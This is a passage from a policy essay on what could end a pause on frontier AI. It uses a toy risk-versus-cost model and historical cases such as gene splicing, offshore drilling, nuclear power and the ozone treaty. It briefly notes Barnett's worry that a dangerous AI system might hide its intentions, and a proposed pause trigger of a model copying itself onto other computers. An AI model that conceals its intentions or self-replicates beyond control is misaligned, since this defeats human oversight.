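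### When falling fear meets rising cost

Aizenman's model is mainly about the falling estimate of danger. During an AI pause, the benefits people think they are losing might grow at the same time. A calculation with invented numbers can show how these two trends combine, but not when a real pause would end.

Let R be the perceived risk that the pause guards against and C its perceived cost, both measured on the same scale, with t the number of years since the pause began. Risk starts at five times cost and halves every three years, while cost doubles every two:

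R(t) = 5 × 2^(−t/3)

C(t) = 2^(t/2)

The two are equal when

5 × 2^(−t/3) = 2^(t/2)

5 = 2^(t/2 + t/3) = 2^(5t/6)

t = (6/5) × log₂ 5 ≈ 1.2 × 2.32 ≈ 2.8 years

log₂ 5 is the power to which 2 must be raised to give 5. If only one of the trends is present, the lines take much longer to cross.

| What changes | Condition for crossing | Years until crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls and cost rises | 5 = 2^(5t/6) | 2.8 |
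| Risk falls, cost stays fixed | 5 = 2^(t/3) | 7.0 |
| Cost rises, risk stays fixed | 5 = 2^(t/2) | 4.6 |

Doubling the initial perceived risk, to ten times cost, would delay the crossing by only 1.2 years, to 4.0 years. An incident that doubled perceived risk at some point before the crossing would also delay it by 1.2 years.

The rate at which risk falls is at least plausible. In Gallagher's study, the rise in insurance among people who had only seen a nearby flood on television lasted six years, so a steady decline would have halved it in about three. No similar evidence supports the doubling of cost every two years, which represents Barnett's expectation that restraint will become more costly as society comes to depend on AI.

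The calculation assumes that both trends continue forever, which guarantees that they cross. But if part of the fear rested on arguments that still seemed sound, perceived risk might never fall below 3, and if cost levelled off at 2, the lines would never meet. The calculation also treats the two trends as independent, although the affect heuristic suggests that people who come to resent the cost may start to see less danger as well. Finally, it leaves out people's preference for the status quo, which could keep a pause in place well after most of them thought its harms outweighed its benefits.

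It also treats the public as one person who can end the pause alone. In practice, officials with their own views and interests decide when to lift restrictions.

### Whether leaders follow the public

There is good evidence that politicians often follow public opinion. In 1983 the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published a study of 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large. The same events may have moved both, so this does not prove that public opinion caused the policy changes. The AI super PACs' retreat from competitive races in 2026 also looks like an elite group adjusting to public opinion.

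Other studies show leaders changing public opinion. David Broockman and Daniel Butler arranged for American state legislators to send constituents letters stating their positions on particular issues. Recipients moved towards the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little argument for it. Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle studied American concern about climate change from 2001 to 2013 and found that it depended much more on what political leaders said and on the state of the economy than on extreme weather. If AI works the same way, company leaders who have warned about the danger could reduce public concern just by sounding more relaxed.

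Leaders may also lift restrictions without persuading voters. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and concluded in 2014 that average citizens had almost no influence independent of what wealthy people and organised interests wanted. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. That agreement would not protect an AI pause that voters still favoured but investors did not.

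American politicians have already rejected one kind of pause while public unease was high. Leicht reports that moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill within hours, using labels such as "idiocy" and "China First". He thinks that by condemning a pause, moderates can easily show that their own AI proposals are not against growth or technology. Leicht opposes a pause himself, but if he is right, some politicians would gain by attacking one even before voters had lost interest.

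Politicians probably have the most reason to follow public opinion when an issue could decide an election. Once the issue matters less to voters, politicians can listen to donors and colleagues at little risk. Leaders could therefore adopt a pause because the public is frightened, and later decide largely on their own whether to lift it.

### Rivalry as a separate reason to resume

National leaders may want to end a pause while voters are still afraid of AI and hardly notice the benefits they are missing, because leaders worry about losing ground to another country. The White House has already cited competition with China in refusing to slow AI. A defence minister may want new models only because a rival might get them first, whether or not they would improve voters' lives.

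Suppose officials in the toy calculation share the public's view of risk and cost but add a constant 1 to the cost for the danger of falling behind. Their risk and cost lines cross after about 2.1 years, while the public's cross after 2.8. For about eight months, officials would want to lift a pause that the public still thought worthwhile.

An agreement among most countries may not remove the concern. Leicht argues that a single country outside the agreement could become the new centre of AI development, and that some governments would have reason to take that role. They could attract the investment that other countries had turned away and win support at home by defying an unpopular United States.

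Officials also see secret intelligence that voters cannot check. This may let them respond early to a real threat, but it makes threats easy to exaggerate. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States had more.

Rivalry can end a pause quickly, but fear of a rival can also be a reason to keep to a pause while the rival does. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without signing a treaty. For almost three years, each side knew that if it tested a weapon, the other could do the same. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later, although many people still feared radioactive fallout.

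## Restrictions that were lifted: gene splicing, offshore drilling and nuclear power

If fading fear and visible lost benefits can end a restriction, then in past cases public worry should have declined before officials acted, and a lost benefit should have become visible at about the same time. American rules on gene splicing, American bans on offshore drilling and Japan's nuclear shutdown all followed alarm about a technology and later ended, wholly or in part, but each case shows only some of these signs.

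### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from one organism to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA, or gene splicing. They usually put the result into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium that copies the new gene as it multiplies, which it does quickly. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a colleague telephoned to warn him that bacteria carrying SV40 genes might escape from the laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Nobody could rule this out, though there was no evidence that it would happen, and Berg put off the work.

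In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including putting genes from animal viruses into bacteria and giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Every laboratory complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The full halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that only four or five raised their hands against the final statement. One was James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. He had helped to plan the 1974 letter but later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the magazine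 Distillations.

A long slowdown followed the halt. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which Donald Fredrickson directed and which funded most American research in the field, issued guidelines that matched precautions to the supposed danger of each experiment. The mildest level required only ordinary good practice, while the strictest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists with federal funding had to follow the guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

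Public alarm peaked after the scientists had gone back to work. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council stopped the riskier experiments for several months, then adopted the NIH guidelines as a local law. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after biologists lobbied him. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a federal commission that could license laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. But Kennedy put off action in September 1977, the journalist Victor McElheny recalls in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote, according to *The NIH Recombinant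 DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982).

NIH then lowered the precautions it required for many experiments at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered them again for K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with K-12 altogether. Two leading biologists, one of them an organiser of Asilomar, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. In February 1982 the NIH advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for NIH-funded institutions, though by then few experiments needed permission.

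Research had given the committee good reasons to relax, which Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). In June 1977, 45 specialists in infectious disease and microbiology met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that K-12 does not thrive in the human gut, and that the carriers of new genes allowed under the rules had not spread from K-12 to other gut bacteria. Researchers had also tried and failed to make K-12 dangerous by adding genes known to help bacteria cause disease.

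A later experiment tested a risk closer to Berg's original worry. Scientists put the DNA of polyoma, the virus that most readily causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli* and exposed animals to the bacteria. The animals developed no tumours, although injecting a few molecules of the same DNA directly can cause them.

Newspapers had also suggested that bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might colonise people and upset their hormones. Experts at a 1980 workshop considered a worst case in which the bacteria escaped, replaced all the normal *E. coli* in someone's gut and devoted 30 per cent of their protein production to insulin, all of which the person absorbed. That would add 0.6 units of insulin a day, about 2 per cent of the 25 to 30 units a healthy body makes.

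None of this proved that gene splicing was safe. The experiments covered one kind of bacterium, and critics suggested that polyoma might be an unusual virus. The dates also don't quite fit a purely scientific explanation for relaxing the rules. The NIH committee first met to consider changes in May 1977, a month before the Falmouth meeting, and the polyoma results did not appear in a journal until 1979, after the first relaxation.

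Insulin could explain some of the hurry. People with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, so the appeal of bacteria that made human insulin was easy to understand. Researchers in California put the rat insulin gene into bacteria in 1977, and a new company, Genentech, produced human insulin the following year. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how commercial hopes and safety worries had grown together since the first cloning experiments. McElheny adds that politicians came to see biotechnology as an important industry that Japan might take if America faltered.

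Wright (2016) goes further, arguing in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* that governments, companies and scientists ended the controls by pressing their own interests, without anyone having resolved the technical questions. Britain's experience partly supports this. Its advisory committee included trade unionists who spoke for laboratory workers, and for a couple of years its policy differed from America's. After 1978, worries about foreign competition prevailed and the two policies converged. But officials in both countries were also reading the same studies, which could explain the convergence.

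The research probably mattered more than the promise of insulin. Some of the people who had first asked for caution changed their minds, as one would expect if the danger had turned out to be smaller than they had feared. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, another organiser of Asilomar, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly, according to the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Singer and her colleagues stood to gain from looser rules because the existing ones slowed their own work. But impatience alone would not explain why NIH relaxed the rules most for K-12, the strain researchers had tested most thoroughly, while experts still wanted to prohibit experiments such as moving genes for known toxins into bacteria.

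It is hard to tell whether the public had become less afraid, because pollsters asked few questions about gene splicing at the time. *Mixed views of biotech* reports that 58 per cent of Americans in a 1980 survey thought the benefits of science would outweigh the risks, compared with 62 per cent in a later one. The change is small, and the question was about science in general. Congress considered several bills to regulate gene splicing between 1977 and 1980 and passed none of them, yet even in 1986 most Americans wanted strict regulation of genetic engineering.

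Laboratories went on splicing genes throughout the slowdown, so each year without an accident gave some evidence that the work was safe. The rules from Asilomar did make it harder to find out what the risks were, as Fredrickson writes in his memoir. An AI pause that let researchers study powerful models under safeguards could produce similar reasons for ending it. If nobody could run such models, the case for ending the pause would have to rest on other grounds.

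The rules on gene splicing delayed research by two or three years at most, according to the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Scheffler (2025) argues that the disputes around Boston helped companies to begin operating there. If the rules had visibly held back insulin for a decade, patients as well as scientists might have pressed to drop them.

### Offshore drilling

On 28 January 1969 a well blew out beneath an oil platform off Santa Barbara, California. About three million gallons of oil escaped, fouling 35 miles of coast and killing thousands of seabirds, according to NRDC, an environmental campaign group. The federal government imposed a moratorium on drilling and overhauled its safety rules, as the Marine Mammal Commission notes.

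The long ban began twelve years later, in 1981, when Congress stopped the sale of drilling leases off northern California by forbidding the Interior Department to spend money on them. Almost every member of Congress from California, in both parties, supported this, according to the *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling*. The measure lasted only a year, but Congress kept renewing and extending it. By 2008 the bans covered nearly 86 per cent of the seabed under federal control, according to *Background Briefing* (2008). President George H. W. Bush had added a separate ban in 1990.

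The restriction on offshore drilling lasted 26 years, even though it would have lapsed if politicians had not kept renewing it. Oil was cheap for much of that time, so most Americans had no obvious reason to resent the restriction.

Then the price of crude oil nearly doubled in a year (Humphries, 2008, *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf*). American petrol rose from about $3 a gallon in February 2008 to more than $4 in June. In both months the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the country should prioritise producing more energy or conserving it. The share who chose production, which included drilling, rose from 35 to 47 per cent, and the share who chose conservation fell from 55 to 45. By September about two-thirds of Americans favoured more offshore drilling.

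Republicans and the oil industry used this to campaign for more drilling. More than a million people signed a petition with the slogan "Drill Here, Drill Now, Pay Less". President George W. Bush lifted the presidential ban in July and threatened to veto any spending bill that renewed the congressional one. Democrats controlled Congress, but with an election five weeks away, they let the ban expire on 30 September.

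Drivers could see the price of petrol at every station they passed, but the drilling ban had very little effect on it. The Energy Department's statisticians had estimated in 2007 that opening the closed waters would not significantly affect oil production or prices before 2030, because companies take years to find oil and build platforms. Petrol fell below $2 before the end of 2008, and the newly opened seabed played no part in the fall. So people can turn against a restriction because of a benefit that lifting it would not bring, or would not bring for decades. Campaigners against an AI pause could likewise blame the pause for whatever hardship was in the news.

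Fading fear explains less of the change in opinion, which took only four months. The Santa Barbara spill was 39 years old, and whatever alarm it had caused must have faded long before. Fading fear may explain why so few people objected. Officials had recorded 124 spills, totalling about 17,700 barrels, from hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, but few people had heard of them. Supporters of drilling said that rigs in the Gulf of Mexico had come through both hurricanes without a serious spill.

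This confidence lasted until 2010. On 2 April, President Barack Obama defended his plan to open more waters to drilling by saying that modern oil rigs generally didn't cause spills. Eighteen days later, the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil poured out of the well for 87 days.

Pew's polls followed the effect on support for more offshore drilling.

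| Date of poll | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | 63% |
| June 2010, with the well still leaking | 44% |
| March 2011 | 57% |
| March 2012 | 65% |

The worst offshore spill in American history reduced support for drilling by about a third, but support recovered in less than two years. Petrol was also approaching $4 a gallon again by early 2012, so the recovery was not only due to people forgetting the spill.

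Government policy only partly recovered. The Obama administration halted deep-water drilling in May 2010 and let it resume in October, but in December it dropped the plan to open new areas. By May 2011, temporary bans still covered some waters, though most of the federal seabed was free of them (Hagerty, 2011, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*). Lifting a ban also doesn't mean anyone will use the permission. By 2024, the federal government had still not sold a new lease off the Atlantic or Pacific coast, partly because the coastal states objected.

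### Nuclear power in Japan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Japan had 54 reactors at the time, which together produced more than a quarter of its electricity. Operators shut the others down one by one, mostly for routine inspections, and could not get permission to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted and ran for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015.

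Support for nuclear energy in Japan fell from 62 per cent before the Fukushima accident to 39 per cent a month after it, according to The Asia-Pacific Journal (2012). By June 2011 nearly three-quarters of voters wanted to give it up, either at once or gradually. The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has asked every year since 2013 whether the idle reactors should restart. The 2024 results come from the newspaper, and those for other years come from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*.

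| Year | For restarting | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2021 | About 30% | 50–60% |
| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| 2024 | 50% | 35% |

Support for restarting reactors hardly changed over nine polls in a row, which suggests that fear of nuclear power did not fade steadily. In Gallagher's flood study, by contrast, insurance coverage fell back to normal within nine years. Perhaps a nuclear accident is more memorable than a flood. The clean-up also kept Fukushima in the news, and tens of thousands of people could not go home.

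Higher electricity prices did not change support for restarting reactors at first either. Japan had to replace its nuclear power with imported gas, oil and coal, and by 2014 households were paying about a quarter more for electricity than before the accident.

Fuel prices began to climb around the world in 2021, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Japan Times (2022) reported that support for restarting reactors rose from 44 per cent in September 2021 to 53 per cent in March 2022 in polls by the business newspaper Nikkei. Electricity prices were surging, and officials had just warned of power shortages in Tokyo. Nikkei asked whether reactors should restart if safety could be ensured, which may be why it found a majority a year before the Asahi did. In the Asahi's 2023 poll, 81 per cent of people said energy costs had become a heavier burden.

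So the second rise in costs changed opinion, while the first did not. The second was sharper and came with a threat of blackouts. It also came eleven years after the accident instead of two or three, and higher bills may sway people more once they are less afraid. If so, both causes of fading support, declining alarm and visible lost benefits, were at work. People may also have come to trust the new nuclear regulator, which had imposed much tougher safety standards in 2013. We can't tell from the polls how much each of these factors mattered.

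The polls suggest that the fear had not gone. In 2023 the Asahi's respondents split almost evenly, 45 to 46 per cent, over whether to build new reactors. Restarting an existing plant offers cheaper power soon, while a new reactor would take many years to build. People could also see the existing plants sitting idle while they paid for imported gas. But opposition to restarts had still fallen in the 2024 poll, which came weeks after a large earthquake damaged equipment at the idle Shika nuclear plant.

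Public opinion explains little about when Japan's reactors restarted. The Liberal Democratic Party, which wanted them running again, returned to power in December 2012. Ten of the fourteen reactors that had restarted by the end of 2025 did so before 2022, while most people still opposed restarts in polls. Voters chose parties on other issues, so this opposition did little to hurt the government, which kept winning national elections. Safety reviews, lawsuits and reluctant local authorities delayed the restarts far more than public opposition did.

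The change in opinion let the government go further. In February 2023 the cabinet approved a policy of restarting as many reactors as possible, running old ones beyond sixty years and building new ones.

By December 2025, 14 of Japan's 33 usable reactors had restarted and operators were dismantling 21 others, DW reported. The next reactor due to restart was at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The plant belongs to TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, and the government wanted it to help reduce fuel imports, according to The Asia Business Daily. *Japan to restart world's largest nuclear power plant* (Oelofse, 2025) describes protests against the plan in the nearby city of Niigata. In a survey by the prefecture that autumn, 60 per cent of residents said the conditions for a restart had not been met. TEPCO started the reactor in January 2026, stopped it within days because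 of an alarm in the control rod system, and restarted it in February.

Residents of Niigata would be among the first to suffer from an accident, while most of the plant's electricity goes to Tokyo. An AI catastrophe would not be confined to one region, so an AI pause may have no equivalent of the plant's neighbours, who stayed worried longer than everyone else.

### Sweden and Belgium

Swedes voted on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and parliament then decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. Sweden closed two, in 1999 and 2005, and missed the deadline for the rest. In June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. The government elected in 2022 removed the limit of ten reactors, and in 2025 parliament approved state loans for building more. Six old reactors still run, and companies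 have yet to build a new one.

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close its seven reactors by 2025. Three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest running for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by a large majority. The repeal came too late for some of the other five reactors, and all five had closed by the end of 2025. The two newest can run until 2035.

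Both countries had chosen deadlines more than twenty years away, which made the decision easy for the politicians who took it. Most of the difficulty came as the deadline approached and someone had to decide where the electricity would come from. By then, there was also a second argument for keeping reactors, which was that they produce very little carbon dioxide. But a gas shortage did not always lead to a reversal. Germany, which depended more on Russian gas than either country, delayed its nuclear exit by only a few months and closed its last reactors in April 2023.

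### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union ended the informal moratorium on nuclear testing that the three nuclear powers had kept since late 1958. The moratorium began when radioactive fallout was turning up in milk and children's teeth. No inspectors checked compliance. President Dwight Eisenhower had already announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb two months later.

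By July 1961 American opinion had shifted, and a Gallup poll found more than two to one support for resuming nuclear tests. Suspicion that the Soviet Union was testing in secret is a more likely cause than boredom. The United States still held off testing despite this support.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already decided to resume testing in the autumn, and he told his weapons scientists so on 10 July. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed him a note arguing that this would help the Americans more than the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The tests began on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviets carried out more than fifty in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

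Soviet citizens had no say in this, and American voters' impatience had not been enough by itself. Fear of fallout had not disappeared either, and two years later the same three governments signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. A pause on frontier AI could end the same way if a government secretly prepared a large training run and announced it only when ready to begin.

### The cases side by side

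| Case | Restricted | Had fear faded? | Benefit in view | What best explains the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, United States | 1974 to about 1982 | Unclear, with few polls | Human insulin | Research that showed a smaller danger, with commercial hopes adding pressure |
| Offshore drilling, United States | 1981 to 2008 | Probably, long before | Cheaper petrol, though drilling would not have provided it soon | The price of petrol in an election year |
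| Nuclear power, Japan | From 2011, with 15 reactors restarted by early 2026 | Little sign of it before 2022 | Cheaper and more reliable electricity | Government policy, then energy prices |
| Nuclear power, Sweden and Belgium | 1980 to 2010, and 2003 to 2025 | Partly | Reliable, low-carbon electricity | Energy needs as the deadlines approached, and changes of government |
| Nuclear tests | 1958 to 1961 | Not entirely | Better weapons | A decision by the Soviet leadership |

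The table includes only restrictions that ended, so it can't show how often restrictions end. It can also make the causes look stronger than they are. Looking back from a reversal, one can usually find some loss or expense that people were complaining about shortly before, as Americans complained about petrol prices in 2008. But petrol was also expensive in 1981, when Congress first imposed the offshore drilling ban, and Japanese households put up with more expensive electricity for years without coming to support reactor restarts.

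## What keeps a restriction in place after alarm has faded

The restrictions on ozone-destroying chemicals, genetically modified crops and German nuclear power all outlasted the alarm that produced them. Three examples of restrictions that lasted are not enough to estimate how often restrictions last, but they do show what can keep one in place after fear fades.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Interest then faded, and DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two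 years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They soon tightened the agreement, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996.

In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about the ozone layer fell from about half in 1989 to about a third in 2004. But governments kept tightening the Montreal Protocol, and none has left it.

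The best clue to why the American phase-out of CFCs lasted is a failed attempt to repeal it in 1995. Tom DeLay, a senior Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced the repeal bill, but the chemical industry's trade group opposed it because its members had spent heavily on substitutes and needed the ban to make customers switch. Consumers also had little to complain about, since their new refrigerators kept food just as cold.

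The treaty was weaker where substitutes were poor. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills soil pests, in 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said nothing else worked as well, and the United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its earlier use. The exemptions shrank as growers found alternatives, and the last ones covered 2016.

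During an AI pause, existing models could only partly fill the role that the new refrigerants did. They could do many everyday jobs, but a researcher who needs a more capable model would have nothing to switch to. Yearly measurements of the ozone hole also kept the danger visible while the treaty was working, but nobody can measure a catastrophe that a pause is holding off.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

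Genetically modified American soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef. Campaigners and newspapers attacked the new food, supermarkets removed it, and from late 1998 the EU stopped approving modified crops. This unofficial moratorium ended in 2004, after the EU had passed tougher rules on testing, tracing and labelling. Even so, European farmers have since grown only one modified crop on a significant scale, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

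In 2010, 66 per cent of EU citizens surveyed said they worried about genetically modified ingredients. Very few now fear them, according to Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a legal analysis, which finds this unsurprising given that people almost never find such food on their plates. Later surveys worded the question differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

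The restriction lasted longest where Europeans gave up the least because of it. Shoppers had little reason to want the rules relaxed, because the early crops' resistance to insects or weedkillers helped farmers but made food no tastier and hardly any cheaper. Where Europeans did want the benefits of genetic modification, they mostly got them. People with diabetes injected insulin made by modified bacteria, and livestock farmers fed their animals modified soya from the Americas, which the EU kept approving for import.

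Some businesses came to depend on the restriction. Ohne Gentechnik (2026), a German association whose name means "without genetic engineering", promotes a label for unmodified food. In June 2026 it was also campaigning for labels to help shoppers recognise products of newer genetic techniques.

Those newer techniques include CRISPR, which can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the old rules covered them too. In 2023 the European Commission proposed looser rules, which the EU adopted on 17 June 2026. According to the Commission, the new rules entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028.

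The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes the reform's two categories of edited plants. If a plant's changes could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding, its developer need only show that it qualifies for category 1, and the law then treats it like any other plant. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, which also requires all three. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide cannot enter category 1. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no route to approval.

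Politicians relaxed the rules once they could name benefits the public might want. In *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the European Parliament promises crops that withstand drought and pests, yield more and need less pesticide. Verfassungsblog also describes a fear of falling behind other countries. Forgone benefits and rivalry can therefore weaken even an old restriction, but here they took more than twenty years and loosened only part of it. Plant breeders, farmers and food companies have sued to overturn the reform, according to *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, a report from GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops.

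### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany passed a law in 2002 to close its reactors gradually. In 2010, 24 years after the Chernobyl accident, Angela Merkel's government allowed them to run an average of 12 years longer. The Fukushima disaster came a few months later. Merkel suspended the oldest reactors for three months, and in June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

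Germany's last three nuclear reactors were still running when Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared. In August 2022, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 15 per cent of Germans wanted to close them on schedule. The rest were split about evenly between running them for a few more months and using nuclear power for the long term. Chancellor Olaf Scholz let the reactors run until 15 April 2023, and their operators shut them down that day. In another ARD poll that month, 59 per cent called the decision to close them wrong and 34 per cent right.

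A restriction can survive the loss of majority support as well as the loss of attention. In Germany, the Greens, who had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, sat in the governing coalition and would accept only a short delay to the nuclear phase-out. The power companies did not fight to keep their reactors open. They had settled with the government for €2.4 billion in compensation in 2021, and had planned for years around closure, so they had ordered no new fuel. In 2025 the Christian Democrats campaigned on examining whether the reactors could restart, but they dropped the idea when they formed a coalition with the Social Democrats, by which time engineers were dismantling the reactors.

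Like Germany, Belgium faced a gas shortage, had Greens in its government and dealt with a reluctant reactor owner, yet it kept two reactors running. The outcomes may have differed because nuclear power supplied about half of Belgium's electricity, while Germany's last three reactors supplied about 6 per cent of Germany's.

### Why repeal is hard

Restrictions persist partly because of status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. In 1991 Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo described a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable supplies and some with frequent power cuts. Both groups could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of each group preferred what they already had, and only about 6 per cent preferred what the other group had. People who have lived for some years with existing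 AI models might similarly regard a pause as normal.

The number of people who must agree to a change also matters. The political scientist George Tsebelis called them veto players and argued that policy becomes harder to change as they grow in number and disagree more. After the Commission proposed looser rules on gene editing, negotiators took until December 2025 to agree on a text. National governments approved it in April 2026 and Parliament in June, according to *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026), a statement from DFG, Germany's main research funder.

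In 1986 the US Congress closed many tax breaks and lowered rates, but over the following years it added hundreds of new breaks. Neither explanation accounts for this. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared the 1986 reform with other American laws that served the general public at the expense of organised groups, and asked why some lasted after the publicity ended and others did not.

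Patashnik argued that a lasting reform changes who is fighting over it. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the board that had set fares and routes, so airlines would have no regulator left to lobby for the old protections. New airlines entered, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around the new rules. A 1990 law gave power stations tradable permits to emit sulphur dioxide, and companies that had bought permits or installed equipment to cut emissions would have lost money if the law had been repealed. The tax reform, by contrast, left the same committees in charge and the same lobbyists pressing them, and few people had made investments that depended on keeping it.

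The ozone treaty fits this account well. DuPont and its competitors came to support it because they could sell the substitutes. An AI pause would create some businesses with a stake in it, such as auditors and makers of chip-monitoring equipment, but they would be tiny compared with the companies building data centres. A pause might gain more support from workers whose jobs it protected. AI companies could also adapt by earning their profits from existing models, much as German power companies planned for a future without reactors.

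### Whether a temporary pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett, whose fear of an indefinite pause came up in the 2023 debate, roughly estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date. A government might write an indefinite ban into law, extend a temporary one, or set requirements so strict that nobody could meet them.

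Barnett had two main reasons to think that governments would keep extending a pause. First, nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, since a dangerous system might hide its intentions. A government that demanded proof could therefore wait for decades. Second, if chips kept improving during the pause, companies could train far more powerful models as soon as it ended. The longer the pause lasted, the larger this jump in power would be, and the more frightening it would be to end the pause. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, might also defend it.

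His historical examples are mixed. The gene-splicing moratorium ended quickly, and so did the American government's pause in funding experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which lasted from 2014 to 2017. He cites Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 as one that became long-lasting. But a law to close the reactors had existed since 2002, and Merkel had loosened it only months before the moratorium, which therefore led Germany back to its old policy.

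Europe's rules on genetically modified crops support Barnett's view better. An approval process replaced an unofficial halt, but few developers thought it worth attempting, even after fear had declined. Verfassungsblog criticises the EU for treating full scientific certainty as the ideal and ignoring the benefits it gives up, which is close to what Barnett expects for AI.

Still, Europeans could do without modified maize, and Germany could burn coal and import electricity. Barnett himself thinks AI could make people vastly richer. He also thinks a country would gain so much by breaking an indefinite ban that only something like a global police state could enforce the ban for decades. That makes an AI pause harder to keep than the restrictions that lasted. His worry that a pause would persist is most plausible for the early years, when few people would notice what they were missing, and for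 a law that makes developers prove safety before proceeding.

### Ending a pause on a test

A conditional pause is meant to depend on a test instead of on public alarm. For example, a law might stop a company from training more capable models once its best model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. The company could resume training when it had shown that it could contain such a model. It would give up nothing until a model reached that point, which should reduce opposition at the start. Later, anyone who wanted to lift the pause would have to argue about the test, even if the public had lost interest.

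Officials relaxed gene-splicing rules most for the bacterium that researchers had tested most, which gives some support to this design. But nobody had written down in 1976 what results would be enough to relax the rules. If a pause's condition is vague, officials could end the pause by simply declaring the condition met. An impossible condition could lead to Barnett's indefinite pause.

The condition for lifting a restriction can also make it depend on public alarm again. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. If the public merely lost its fear, that might count as buy-in, and only the lack of scientific agreement would then keep the ban in place.

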